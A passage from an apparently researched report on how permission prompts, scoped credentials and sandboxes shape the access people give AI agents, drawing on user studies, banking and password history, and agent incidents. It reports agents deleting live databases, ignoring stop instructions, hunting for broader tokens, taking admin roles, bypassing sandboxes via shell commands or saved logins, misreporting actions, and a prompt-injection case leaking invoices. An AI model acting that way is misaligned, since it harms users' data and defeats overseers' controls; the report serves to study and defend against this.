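The last column leaves out everyone whose rule was "never" or "allow". Someone who had banned access to private information would probably have refused to let the agent read their messages, but never saw the prompt. Leaving such people out raises the approval rate even if nobody has become more permissive. When everyone is counted, overreach went ahead in 60.4% of cases under standing rules and 40.3% under approval of every action. The gap shrinks from 26.5 points to 20.1, so the missing refusals explain only part of it. Yan couldn't establish why the people who did see prompts approved so many. They may have assumed that any request that still reached them was reasonable because they had already written rules.

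Recruitment may also have biased the comparison. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more for standing rules alone to even up the numbers. The extra recruits didn't create the gap, which was already 25.0 points among the 94 usable participants recruited before them. But only 16 of those 94 had standing rules, when an even split would have given about 31. Yan may have assigned fewer people to that design, or some may have quit when they reached the extra page for setting rules. If the less patient ones quit, those who remained could already have been more accommodating, and the early sample would have the same bias. The number who started under each design would help show whether this happened, but Yan reports only the number who finished.

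Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport, and a traveler can reasonably accept insurance they hadn't thought to request. It is more worrying that people often approved actions they had previously ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle some example cases. "Ask" rules later produced 56 prompts for overreach that the same person had said the assistant should never carry out, and people approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details, such as a price of only $12.

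Yan's other comparison is a small test of whether fewer prompts make people more careful. Participants with automated review saw 10 prompts, while those who had to review every action saw 18. Both groups saw the same seven overreach prompts. The group with automated review blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the other group's 59.6%. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't contradict the decline among Anthropic's testers. But it suggests that removing routine requests won't necessarily make people examine the remaining ones more closely.

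### Checks that demand more of the user

A company can also make approval stricter by giving people more to read before they decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens, each with 20 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

Some violations could not be seen in the agent's request for approval. In one example, a user wants an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. An accounts clerk who sees only the file name and the recipient has no reason to refuse.

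| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Also the user's restriction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

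Volunteers who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests, though they also refused slightly more legitimate ones. The benefit of the final screen over the plain history is uncertain, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 points and the true difference could easily be zero. Even with that screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The final screen's extra protection took time. At these speeds, someone who gets 50 prompts would spend about 28 minutes on them, compared with 14 with the short description. The volunteers also had good reason to keep reading, because half of the requests were unsafe. An employee who reads 50 histories and finds nothing wrong may stop reading them, and the gain would then be smaller at work than in the study.

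In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent's finished work was correct. According to Hossain and colleagues, an interface that helped people find errors faster also increased their false confidence.

People supervising an agent can miss its mistakes and still be confident in the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the built-in checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They were judging code quality, not whether to give an agent access to something, but the result is a reason not to rely on users' own reports of how carefully they review prompts.

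People sometimes welcome extra checks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end of an agent's task with several checks along the way, placed where a mathematical model predicted they would save the most time. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred the additional checks. Participants also finished 13.5% sooner on average with them, because they caught errors before the agent had built on them. When the error came late in the task, the extra checks slowed participants slightly.

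This counts against a simple version of the displacement claim, in which every added check makes people more likely to work around the controls. But these checks saved the participants' own time, whereas a security prompt mostly protects the employer, so Herley's argument about who benefits still applies. The agent also made an error in six of each participant's seven trials, and participants would have had less reason to like checks that rarely found anything.

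Relying on people to catch an agent's bad actions may also be less dependable than preventing those actions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight arrangements. The arrangement affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Plan-based arrangements were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong improvement in people's success at intervening.

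### Permission after an agent's mistake

Willingness to grant access also depends on how the agent behaves. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people online and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. They could answer "always" or "never", or decide for that occasion only. In five of the scenarios, the assistant mistakenly included data that the task didn't need.

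Participants became more cautious when the assistant mistakenly asked for unnecessary data as well as necessary data. The share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, and the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. Part of the first increase may be because participants had fewer chances to choose "always share" in the five scenarios with unnecessary requests than in the fifteen without. Having fewer chances can't explain the second increase, since it should have made "never share" less common too.

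Refusing unnecessary data doesn't show that people stay wary afterwards. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a company can't count on one bad experience to keep its staff alert.

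People also need to recognise a mistake before they can react to it. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants who correctly judged that a task didn't need some data refused to share it about 62% of the time. When they wrongly believed that the task needed the data, they shared it 78% of the time. Most accounts clerks would struggle to say whether a mail connector needs access to the calendar, so they may grant broad access even without pressure from strict controls. Some participants withheld an account password, but the study doesn't report how many of those asked for one refused.

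Wu and colleagues then built software to predict each person's choices, so that an agent would need to ask less often. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% with no record of the person's earlier decisions. But the software predicts what people will choose to share, whether or not the task requires it, and 97% of participants had shared unnecessary data at least once. Even perfect predictions would repeat that oversharing without giving the person another chance to notice it.

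### No way to leave

None of these experiments offered participants an easier route outside the controls, such as finishing the job with a personal API key or another account. Anthropic's testers could approve or refuse a command, and Yan's participants could allow an action, deny it or, in one group, set rules. Participants could leave only by abandoning the study, which removed them from the results. The experiments therefore measure how well people supervise an agent when they have to work within the controls, not displacement.

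Outside the laboratory, people avoid prompts when they can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved automatically approved actions. Some users had turned off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. Incident reports don't show how common this is, but a study that offers only "allow" and "deny" can't record people turning prompts off at all.

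In the break-even rule, these experiments help to estimate r, the loss inside the control, but not b, the share of work outside it. The final screen that Hossain and colleagues tested cut unsafe approvals to 44% of their original level. If losses fell in proportion, 10% of work was already outside the control, and outside work was five times as risky as work under the original prompt, the new screen would reduce total loss as long as no more than about 11 percentage points of work moved outside. The 10% and the fivefold risk are invented figures. The volunteers' higher workload makes some movement plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence of how much.

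An experiment could test whether slow approvals lead people to hand over credentials. Researchers could pay participants to match invoices with an agent before a deadline, and randomly assign them to a quick or a slow approval process. Everyone would have the full login to a dummy mailbox but be told not to give it to the agent. The researchers would then count how many people in each group handed it over. Breaking a study's rule is less serious than breaking an employer's, so the totals might be too high, but the difference between the groups would be direct evidence about the effect of slow approval. To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 20%, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or fewer than half as many as Anthropic recruited.

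## What happened when access rules were changed

Banks, universities and websites have sometimes changed their access rules for thousands or millions of people at once. Comparing people's behavior before and after such a change can give better evidence of cause than a survey or a single set of logs, though other things usually changed at the same time. The best-documented cases involve budgeting apps, passwords and two-factor login, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy.

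### Bank passwords and budgeting apps

A budgeting app needs to read its users' bank transactions. For years, many banks gave outside software no way to do this, so customers gave the app their bank usernames and passwords. The app then logged in as the customer and copied the data, a practice called screen scraping. The login was a broad credential because it could often be used to move money as well as check balances.

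The practice developed in the early 2000s, according to *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), a rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Apps often relied on data aggregators, companies that maintain links to many banks, and the aggregators relied largely on scraping. Scraping helped the market grow quickly, but it also left copies of customers' passwords with other companies and collected more data than the apps needed.

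Most of these customers gave apps their passwords because their banks offered no narrower form of access, not to escape a strict control. The same lack of an alternative is one of the rival explanations for a clerk's shared login. The remedy was to build a narrower option. It works like OAuth, in that the customer logs in and approves the request on the bank's own website, and the app gets a scoped token instead of the password.

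By 2022, at least 100 million US consumers had authorised a company to access their account data, and companies accessed or tried to access accounts more than 50 billion times that year. These totals combine access through passwords and tokens, so they don't show how far password sharing had fallen. Password sharing hadn't ended, since in October 2024 the CFPB called scraping "a still common but risky practice".

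The CFPB also noted that its figures far exceeded those from some other countries' open-banking systems, even allowing for population. It cited Australia and the UK, where open banking's ten-millionth user was announced in July 2024. Americans connected their accounts even without a safe official route.

If people share passwords mainly because they lack alternatives, sharing should be most common at banks that offer no other way for apps to connect. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* reports that software connections are most common at larger banks, and that smaller banks may find them relatively expensive to build and maintain. Comparing password sharing at large and small banks would test this explanation, though their customers may also differ in how many apps they use.

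Customers also had little say in how apps got access to their accounts. A small number of aggregators handle most of the access, so when one switches a large bank from passwords to tokens, the customers of every app it serves switch too, whether or not they care about security. The spread of tokens is therefore weak evidence that individuals will choose a safer route when offered one. It suggests that agent makers could have more influence than the employers who write rules for agents. If an agent's "connect" button led to the mail provider's approval page instead of asking for a password, many clerks would use a token without thinking about it.

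### The US open-banking rule

The CFPB's 2024 rule was meant to speed up the move away from scraping, mainly by making the safe alternative work well. Banks would have to supply data in a standard format, meet a minimum response rate and charge nothing. Apps could collect only what the customer's chosen service reasonably needed, and would have to ask for permission again after a year. Banks couldn't meet their obligations by letting apps scrape, but the rule didn't expressly prohibit scraping. The law firm Proskauer (2024) reported that the lack of a ban dismayed many banks, and that the CFPB expected the new connections to replace most scraping anyway.

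That expectation hasn't been clearly tested. Compliance was to be phased in from April 2026 to April 2030, but in 2025 the CFPB reopened several questions, including whether banks could charge fees and who could request data on a customer's behalf. The second question could matter for AI agents that manage people's money. In NCLC's *Keep a Strong Personal Financial Data Rights Rule* (2025), consumer groups opposed fees and warned that if the rule didn't cover companies that customers had authorised, data might flow only through private agreements or scraping, without the rule's privacy protections.

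In August 2026, the CFPB was moving ahead with lifting the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). The new rule had not appeared by mid-August. At that point, Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the details of the fees.

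If banks charged apps for token access, scraping with customers' passwords would still be free. If apps then went back to scraping, and did so most at the banks with the highest fees, that would be good evidence of displacement. It would be better evidence than the original move to tokens, because token access would already exist and only its price would change. But banks could also block scrapers, so the outcome would depend partly on whether they still allowed scraping.

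### Email passwords and the origin of OAuth

In the mid-2000s, social networks commonly asked new members for their email passwords so that they could search the members' address books for friends. In 2007, web developers completed the first version of OAuth, which lets users grant access without sharing their passwords. Email providers had to support this kind of access before the social networks could stop asking for passwords. As with bank data, the companies on both sides had to change their software, which an employer's rule could not have achieved.

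This history is encouraging for services that add a narrower access option, but it provides little evidence about the effect of stricter controls. Neither the banks nor the email providers started with a usable narrow option and then tightened it.

### Forced password changes

Password expiry is a clearer case of people obeying a strict rule in a way that weakened it. Many organisations made users choose a new password every few months, so that anyone who had stolen the old one would lose access. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) tested whether this worked at the University of North Carolina, which suspended accounts whose owners didn't change their passwords every three months.

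The university gave the researchers 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 defunct accounts, and they cracked 31,075 of the passwords. They then imagined an attacker who knew one of a user's old passwords and wanted a later one. Their software tried to guess the later password by making small changes to the old one, such as replacing an "s" with a "$", increasing a digit by one or moving a number from the end to the front.

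The researchers ran this attack on 7,752 accounts. The most thorough search they tried found the later password for 41% of them, and took under three seconds on average when it succeeded. This result assumes an attacker who can make unlimited guesses, for example against a stolen encrypted file. Locking an account after a few wrong guesses would protect it better, but five guesses were still enough for 13% of accounts, and ten for 18%.

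The 41% may be too high for the university as a whole, because the researchers had to leave out accounts without a suitable cracked password to start from. If the attack had failed on all of those accounts, the rate would have been about 31%.

Users who chose strong passwords didn't always keep up the effort. The attack succeeded on 54% of accounts in the weakest fifth and 22% in the next fifth, but the rate rose again to 40% in the strongest fifth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who had worked hard on a good password may not have wanted to do it again, though they say this needs more testing. That explanation would fit the idea of a compliance budget, in which people have limited effort for following rules.

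Expiry still gave some protection, since this attack failed on more than half of the accounts. The study had no comparison group whose passwords never expired, so it can't show whether the rule led people to choose worse passwords. It does show that nearly everyone can formally comply with a rule that provides much less protection than intended.

The current US government standard for logins, NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management* (2025), prohibits organisations from requiring regular password changes. The previous edition only advised against doing so. The standard's chapter on passwords, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, says organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

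The new edition also bans rules about mixing letters, digits and symbols, but it requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only protection, and organisations must reject passwords that are common or known to have leaked. An organisation that adopts the whole standard changes several rules at once, so if its passwords improve, dropping expiry may not be the reason.

A company could make the same mistake with agents by asking clerks to reapprove a connector every three months. They could comply by clicking "approve" on the same list each time, much as users at the university changed one character of their passwords. But the password results don't count against short-lived credentials for agents, because software can replace a token every hour with a random one that nobody has to invent or remember.

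### Required two-factor login

Most people at three US universities seem to have put up with two-factor login, which adds a second check after the password, usually a tap on a phone or a short code. Two-factor login makes logging in slower, so this suggests that people don't always work around stricter controls.

Carnegie Mellon University required its employees, including students with university jobs, to enroll in two-factor login by April 2017. Colnago, Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *It's not actually that horrible*, found that about 75% of faculty and staff had enrolled by the deadline, compared with about 20% of students. Three months later about half of the students had enrolled, although only those with university jobs had to. Enrollment jumped after the provost emailed everyone about why two-factor login mattered, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the increase was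 due to the deadline and how much to persuasion.

Forced enrollment may have caused some resentment. In a survey three months after the deadline, people who had to enroll had 2.4 times the odds of agreeing more strongly that two-factor login was annoying. Colnago and colleagues had expected bigger differences, and many users found two-factor login easier than they had feared. But only about 13% of the people contacted responded, and 99% of respondents had enrolled, so the survey is weak evidence about people who refused. Students who enrolled by choice could also turn two-factor login off, and the researchers had no data on how many did.

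The same survey has some of the most direct evidence of how stricter controls affect shared logins. Fifty-one students said they let someone else into their accounts, often a parent who paid the tuition bill. With two-factor login, the password was no longer enough. Twenty students had to coordinate with the other person, for example by reading out a code, and 19 said the other person could no longer get in. Only three had registered the other person's phone, which gave that person lasting access.

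For most of these students, the stricter control interrupted or ended the sharing. The numbers are small, and the survey didn't ask about every other way of sharing that the students might have adopted. The university already offered a separate account that showed parents only the financial information, and 16 of the 51 students used it. Another student, who seems not to have known about it, complained about calls from their parents during class and wrote that parents needed "their own access". Similarly, if the company in the accounts clerk's case approved a narrow connector without telling the clerks, they could remain unaware of it.

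Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability*, studied the burden of two-factor login at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of California, Berkeley, which both made it mandatory in 2018. They combined 37.5 million log entries with other researchers' timings. The second check took the average user about 23 minutes a year at Illinois and 16 at Berkeley. About 10% of people spent more than an hour a year on it.

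The two universities reached these fairly similar totals with quite different rules. Illinois required the second check at every login but kept people logged in for 8 to 12 hours. Berkeley logged people out after 15 to 30 minutes of inactivity but let them skip the second check for 30 days on a device they used regularly, which removed 70% of the checks. An employee who compared only one of these settings could easily misjudge which university was stricter.

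Failed attempts may annoy users more than the time the second check takes. More than one in twenty attempts at the check failed or ended early. Most failures took about a minute to fix, but a fifth of users typically didn't log in successfully again until hours or days later. Some may have given up on a task that could wait. Similarly, an agent's user could be more likely to leave over a connector that fails unpredictably than over one that always takes an extra ten seconds.

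Both universities gave temporary codes to people who couldn't complete the second check, for instance because they had lost a phone. About 5% of users used these codes, and about 2% used them more than once. A few tried to make them their normal way of logging in, and one person used them 198 times. This exception could have become routine, as happened in the Norwegian hospitals, but support staff stopped giving codes to people who had reached a yearly limit.

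None of this shows how much safer the universities became. At Illinois, attackers stole passwords at about the same rate before and after the change. Reynolds and colleagues expected this, since two-factor login matters only once someone has the password. They couldn't tell how often it kept the thief out, but they cite a study of Google's login system in which extra challenges, including two-factor login, were over 90% successful against known attackers.

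Users may also mind a new control less once they are used to it. *DuoLungo* (2026) studied routine users of the two-factor system that all three universities used. It points out that people used to password-only logins may have seen the second check as an added burden, while newcomers were likely to treat it as normal. A company that tightens its rules for agents and counts workarounds a week later may therefore overestimate how many will last. It could also underestimate that number if people need time to discover workarounds and teach them to colleagues.

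### Employers that banned AI tools

An employer that banned AI tools and later approved one would offer a more direct test, because its staff would have experienced both a strict rule and a usable alternative. Reliable measurements from such employers seem to be lacking, so most of the argument rests on what employees say they would do. In a TechRadar opinion article, a director at the cyber-risk company Resilience argues that bans don't work, citing a Software AG survey in which 46% of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools after a ban.

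The same figure could support a ban. If the other 54% stopped, unapproved use would fall by roughly half. In the break-even rule, that is a large fall in the share of work done outside the control. In practice, some people would ignore a ban they had said they would obey, and others would become more cautious after colleagues were disciplined. Continuing to use a chatbot despite a ban is also different from giving an agent a mailbox password.

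The interviews at critical-infrastructure organisations suggest that replacing a ban with an approved tool might still leave a good deal of unapproved use. Counts of unapproved use would also be misleading, because approving an agent that employees already secretly use lowers the count even if they all keep running it with a full-access login. The company would instead have to count broad credentials before the ban, during it and after the approval, including those on personal devices.

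### Effort, frequency and ways out

The rules in the bank, password and two-factor cases differed in how much people had to do, how often they had to do it and how easily they could avoid it.

| Change | What people had to do | How often | Easiest way out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks offered tokens | Log in at the bank and approve the request | Once per app, then yearly under the 2024 rule | Give the app the bank password | Scraping was still common in 2024 |
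| University forced password changes | Invent and remember a new password | Every three months | Make a small change to the old one | Software could guess 41% of later passwords |
| Universities required two-factor login | Tap a phone or enter a code, taking about 10 to 20 seconds | About two logins a day at Carnegie Mellon, some without a new check | Use a temporary code, up to a limit | Most people seem to have complied |

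People undermined the password rule more, even though they logged in far more often than they changed their passwords, so frequency alone doesn't explain the results. The effort each time may matter more, since inventing and remembering a password is harder than tapping a phone.

The cases also differed in how easily users could get around the rules. The university's computers could check that a new password was different from the old ones, but not that the user had put thought into it, so a trivial change was enough. With two-factor login, the computers checked for something the user had to have, and no easier substitute would pass. Banks that accepted a scraper's login left the old route open while they built the new one. These cases suggest that a strict control is more likely to last when each use is quick and the system can detect or block easy substitutes. This conclusion is tentative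 because there are only three cases, and they also involved different people, risks and institutions. For example, bank customers can choose among many apps, but students and employees can't easily move to another university over a login screen.

Two-factor login might also block only one of the accounts clerk's ways of giving an agent access. If the company required it for the shared mailbox, the clerk's password would no longer be enough for an agent to log in. The clerk would also have to pass on a code, as the students did when their parents wanted to pay the tuition bill. But an agent running in the clerk's own browser could use a session that was already open, or a device that the mail system was set to remember for 30 days. The company might then find fewer passwords in agents' settings while just as many agents had full access to its mailboxes.

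## What incidents with broadly authorised agents show

Published accounts of agents that caused damage sometimes explain how the agent got such broad access. If the displacement claim is right, some of these accounts should describe a person who gave the agent a broad credential to get round a strict control. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide a small test of this.

### Four incidents

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the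 company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the live database in nine seconds with a single request.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. He wrote that he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete data. He also wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root" (all-powerful), which Railway disputes. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists four levels of access: the whole account, one workspace, one project, and OAuth permissions that the user approves in detail. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which level to pick, so a customer who followed "the path of least resistance" got a more powerful token than necessary.

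Other customers may have missed the narrower levels too. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, people called the scope of command-line tokens "pretty dangerous" and wished for scoped keys. But Crane's complaint may still be partly right, because the first three levels, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for that one project might still have been able to delete its database.

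A second incident, in February 2026, involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to TechBriefly (2026), OpenClaw had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails and did not stop when she sent messages from her phone telling it to, so she had to run to the computer.

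Yue thinks the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. Compaction shortens the record of a long session to fit the model's limited working memory, and her instruction seems to have been lost in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find. As Yan says of this case, an instruction in plain language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. The agent only needed to read the mail to make suggestions, but it was also able to delete messages.

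In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had told the agent many times not to make changes without permission.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, trace the Replit deletion to a database shared between the agent's development work and the live site. They rebuilt the situation offline, using a project whose tests erased records in the shared database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived in all 15 sessions. The original deletion may not have happened exactly this way, but the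 experiment shows that a shared database is enough for an agent to destroy live data while doing ordinary work.

The fourth incident is the least well documented. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all of the computer's environment variables, settings where programs often keep their keys, and leaked live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

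| Incident | What access did the agent have? | Who granted it, and why? | Was a narrower grant available? | What limited or enlarged the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for the whole hosting account | Crane made the token to manage web addresses; the agent found it | Yes, by project, but Railway didn't make the choice obvious | Railway's API deleted data at once; off-site backups saved it |
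| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The ability to delete mail in Yue's main inbox | Yue, after good results on a test inbox | Unclear, but reading the mail would have been enough | The agent ignored stop messages; Yue reached the computer |
| Replit, July 2025 | The ability to change a live database | The development setup, which shared the live site's database | Apparently not in that setup | The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent misreported what it had done |
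| Coding assistant, reported November 2026 | Live passwords and tokens stored on a computer | Probably nobody deliberately; the agent could read the files | Unclear, but a code review shouldn't need live passwords | The agent read whole files, again and again |

### No case of displacement

None of the four incidents provides evidence of displacement, in which a restriction leads someone to give an agent broad access. At PocketOS, and probably in the coding assistant's case, the agent found credentials that people had stored for other purposes. Replit's agent had access to live data because of how the development environment worked. Yue extended her agent's access because she had come to trust it.

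The PocketOS incident comes closest to supporting the idea that strict controls lead users to hand over broad credentials, because Abdelwahab's phrase "path of least resistance" suggests that a clearer choice of tokens might have prevented the broad grant. But by Crane's account, he didn't know that the token he had made was broad, and he hadn't given up on getting a narrow one. Convenience and missing options therefore explain the incident better than strict controls do.

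In two of the cases, the agent broke a strict rule. Yue and Lemkin had both told their agents to wait for permission but left them able to act without it. These cases are a reason to distrust strict instructions as a substitute for narrow credentials, but they are not evidence that users evade controls.

The absence of displacement in these four incidents is weak evidence against it, because at least three of them were unlikely to involve it. Crane and Lemkin were founders who could set their own rules, and Yue seems to have been experimenting on her own initiative. None of them appears to have been waiting for an employer's approval. By contrast, an accounts clerk who lent an agent a login after waiting three weeks for approval would have good reason not to post about it if something went wrong, and the clerk's employer might prefer to keep quiet too.

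*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers a larger set of 290 reports and comes closer to showing displacement. In 41 of the reports, the sandbox didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tasks such as running tests or building a project, and others failed to protect the files inside them. When a sandbox blocks a command, many agents offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. According to the paper, repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off entirely.

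Here a restriction does lead people to widen an agent's access. They change a setting in the official tool rather than hand over a credential, but the result can be similar, because outside the sandbox the agent may be able to read every key and password file that the user's account can open. The study doesn't count how many of the 41 reports ended with someone turning the sandbox off, so it supports the claim that restrictions can lead people to widen access but doesn't show how often this happens.

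### Agents that widen their own access

The PocketOS agent's behaviour resembles displacement. It couldn't proceed with the access it had, so it looked for another credential and found a far more powerful one. Crane doesn't explain what caused the mismatch. If PocketOS had deliberately kept staging credentials separate from live ones, a sensible restriction led to the use of a broad credential, but the agent made the switch without any person choosing it. If the mismatch was a mistake in the settings, no control was involved.

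Anthropic reports a similar case among its own staff. Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site. Automated review blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Again the agent turned from a controlled route to an uncontrolled one, but the cause was a failed upload rather than a stricter rule.

In the billing case described earlier, Claude chose a full administrator role when asked for read-only access. This case is different because Anthropic reports no obstacle that led to it. If the review had missed the change, an auditor who later found the role might have assumed that an impatient employee had asked for it. The auditor would need the original request as well as the list of permissions to establish who widened the access.

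Agents can also get past a restriction without a new credential. In 77 of the 290 reports on misused files, the software's rules covered its built-in tools for reading and changing files but not shell commands. An agent that couldn't open a file with the built-in tool could print its contents with a shell command. Some of these reports describe a weakness rather than actual harm, but they show a company can't assume an agent obeys a limit just because it's in the settings.

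A logged-in browser can give an agent unintended access, just as a stray key can. Australia's government began investigating in September 2026 because an OpenAI agent had got into official health websites, including one for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In Wang and colleagues' offline version of this incident, five current models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. None did so in 30 comparison sessions without the hazard. A clerk who leaves a mailbox open in the browser may therefore give an agent access to it without deciding to.

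### The broad grants that nobody reports

Incident reports can't show how often broad access leads to harm, because they leave out the cases where nothing happened. Yue's agent handled a test inbox for weeks without trouble, and if she had stopped there, few people would have heard of it. Nobody seems to have the real figures, but as an invented example, suppose that 20 companies publicly reported a disaster last year after giving agents an administrator key. If 20,000 companies had given agents such a key, the reported rate would be one in 1,000, but if only 200 had, it would be one in ten.

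Large catalogues don't solve this problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and related systems. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) caused real harm. The rest were mostly demonstrations by security researchers and flaws found before they caused harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the 24% to 40%, so the figure depends heavily on which sources the catalogue includes.

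Among those 336 records in the registry, 8% of the ones about agents that needed a person's approval involved real harm, compared with 54% of the ones about fully autonomous agents. This difference is weak evidence for permission prompts, because nearly all of the records about agents that needed approval came from researchers' demonstrations and disclosures, which rarely involve real victims. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. They also left the agents' level of access out of their analysis, because too few sources reported it.

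Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, 62 of which had no attacker. In 21 of the 72, the main cause was "unchecked authority", meaning the agent took a high-impact action where a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. Some of these agents presumably held broad credentials, but others may only have lacked a confirmation step, so the figure of 21 doesn't show how many had broad credentials.

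It could also be too low. When a report gave several causes, the researchers used the one closest to the agent's decision. They classed another deletion, in which Claude Code removed the live systems of the website DataTalks.Club, as a "wrong target" error. An agent can hit the wrong target only if it has access to it, so broad access may have contributed to many of the 23 incidents in that category. The catalogue has no label for why a person granted the access, which a count of displacement would need.

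Individual reports can be wrong as well. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incidents with the most detailed sources they could open, corrected 76 and found that 2 conflicted with those sources. One of the two had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. People also exaggerate stories as they repeat them. For example, Fortune (2026) quotes a trade show speaker who said OpenClaw had deleted Yue's "entire inbox".

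The agents' explanations deserve even less trust. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. A model generates such an explanation in response to a question, and the explanation may not match what led to the action. Reports that treat it as a confession can make an incident seem better understood than it is.

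Early reports can also overstate the loss. When Crane published his account, he believed his backups had been deleted along with the database, and he was running the company on a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. But Railway kept separate disaster backups, and its chief executive later said his team had restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and the company has since extended the delay to its API.

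A company that used Crane's first post to estimate R, the expected loss outside a control in the break-even rule, would greatly overestimate it. It would be treating one of the worst known cases as the average, the mistake Herley warned about, and using a loss estimate made before the data was recovered. The incident better illustrates how much R can vary with the same broad token. PocketOS would have lost three months of records if the deletion had been immediate and permanent and there had been no separate backup, but it might have lost a few hours of work if the deletion had been delayed by 48 hours.

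## Designing permissions and credentials that users will keep

Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, which protects customers who aren't paying attention and takes none of their time. A permission prompt takes a little time each time it appears and protects only people who read it. The evidence on prompts, passwords and workarounds favours controls like the delay, which require few decisions from users. It also favours making narrow access as easy to get as broad access. These conclusions are inferred from separate findings, and nobody seems to have tested whether users keep a whole design of this kind.

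### Fewer decisions inside a sandbox

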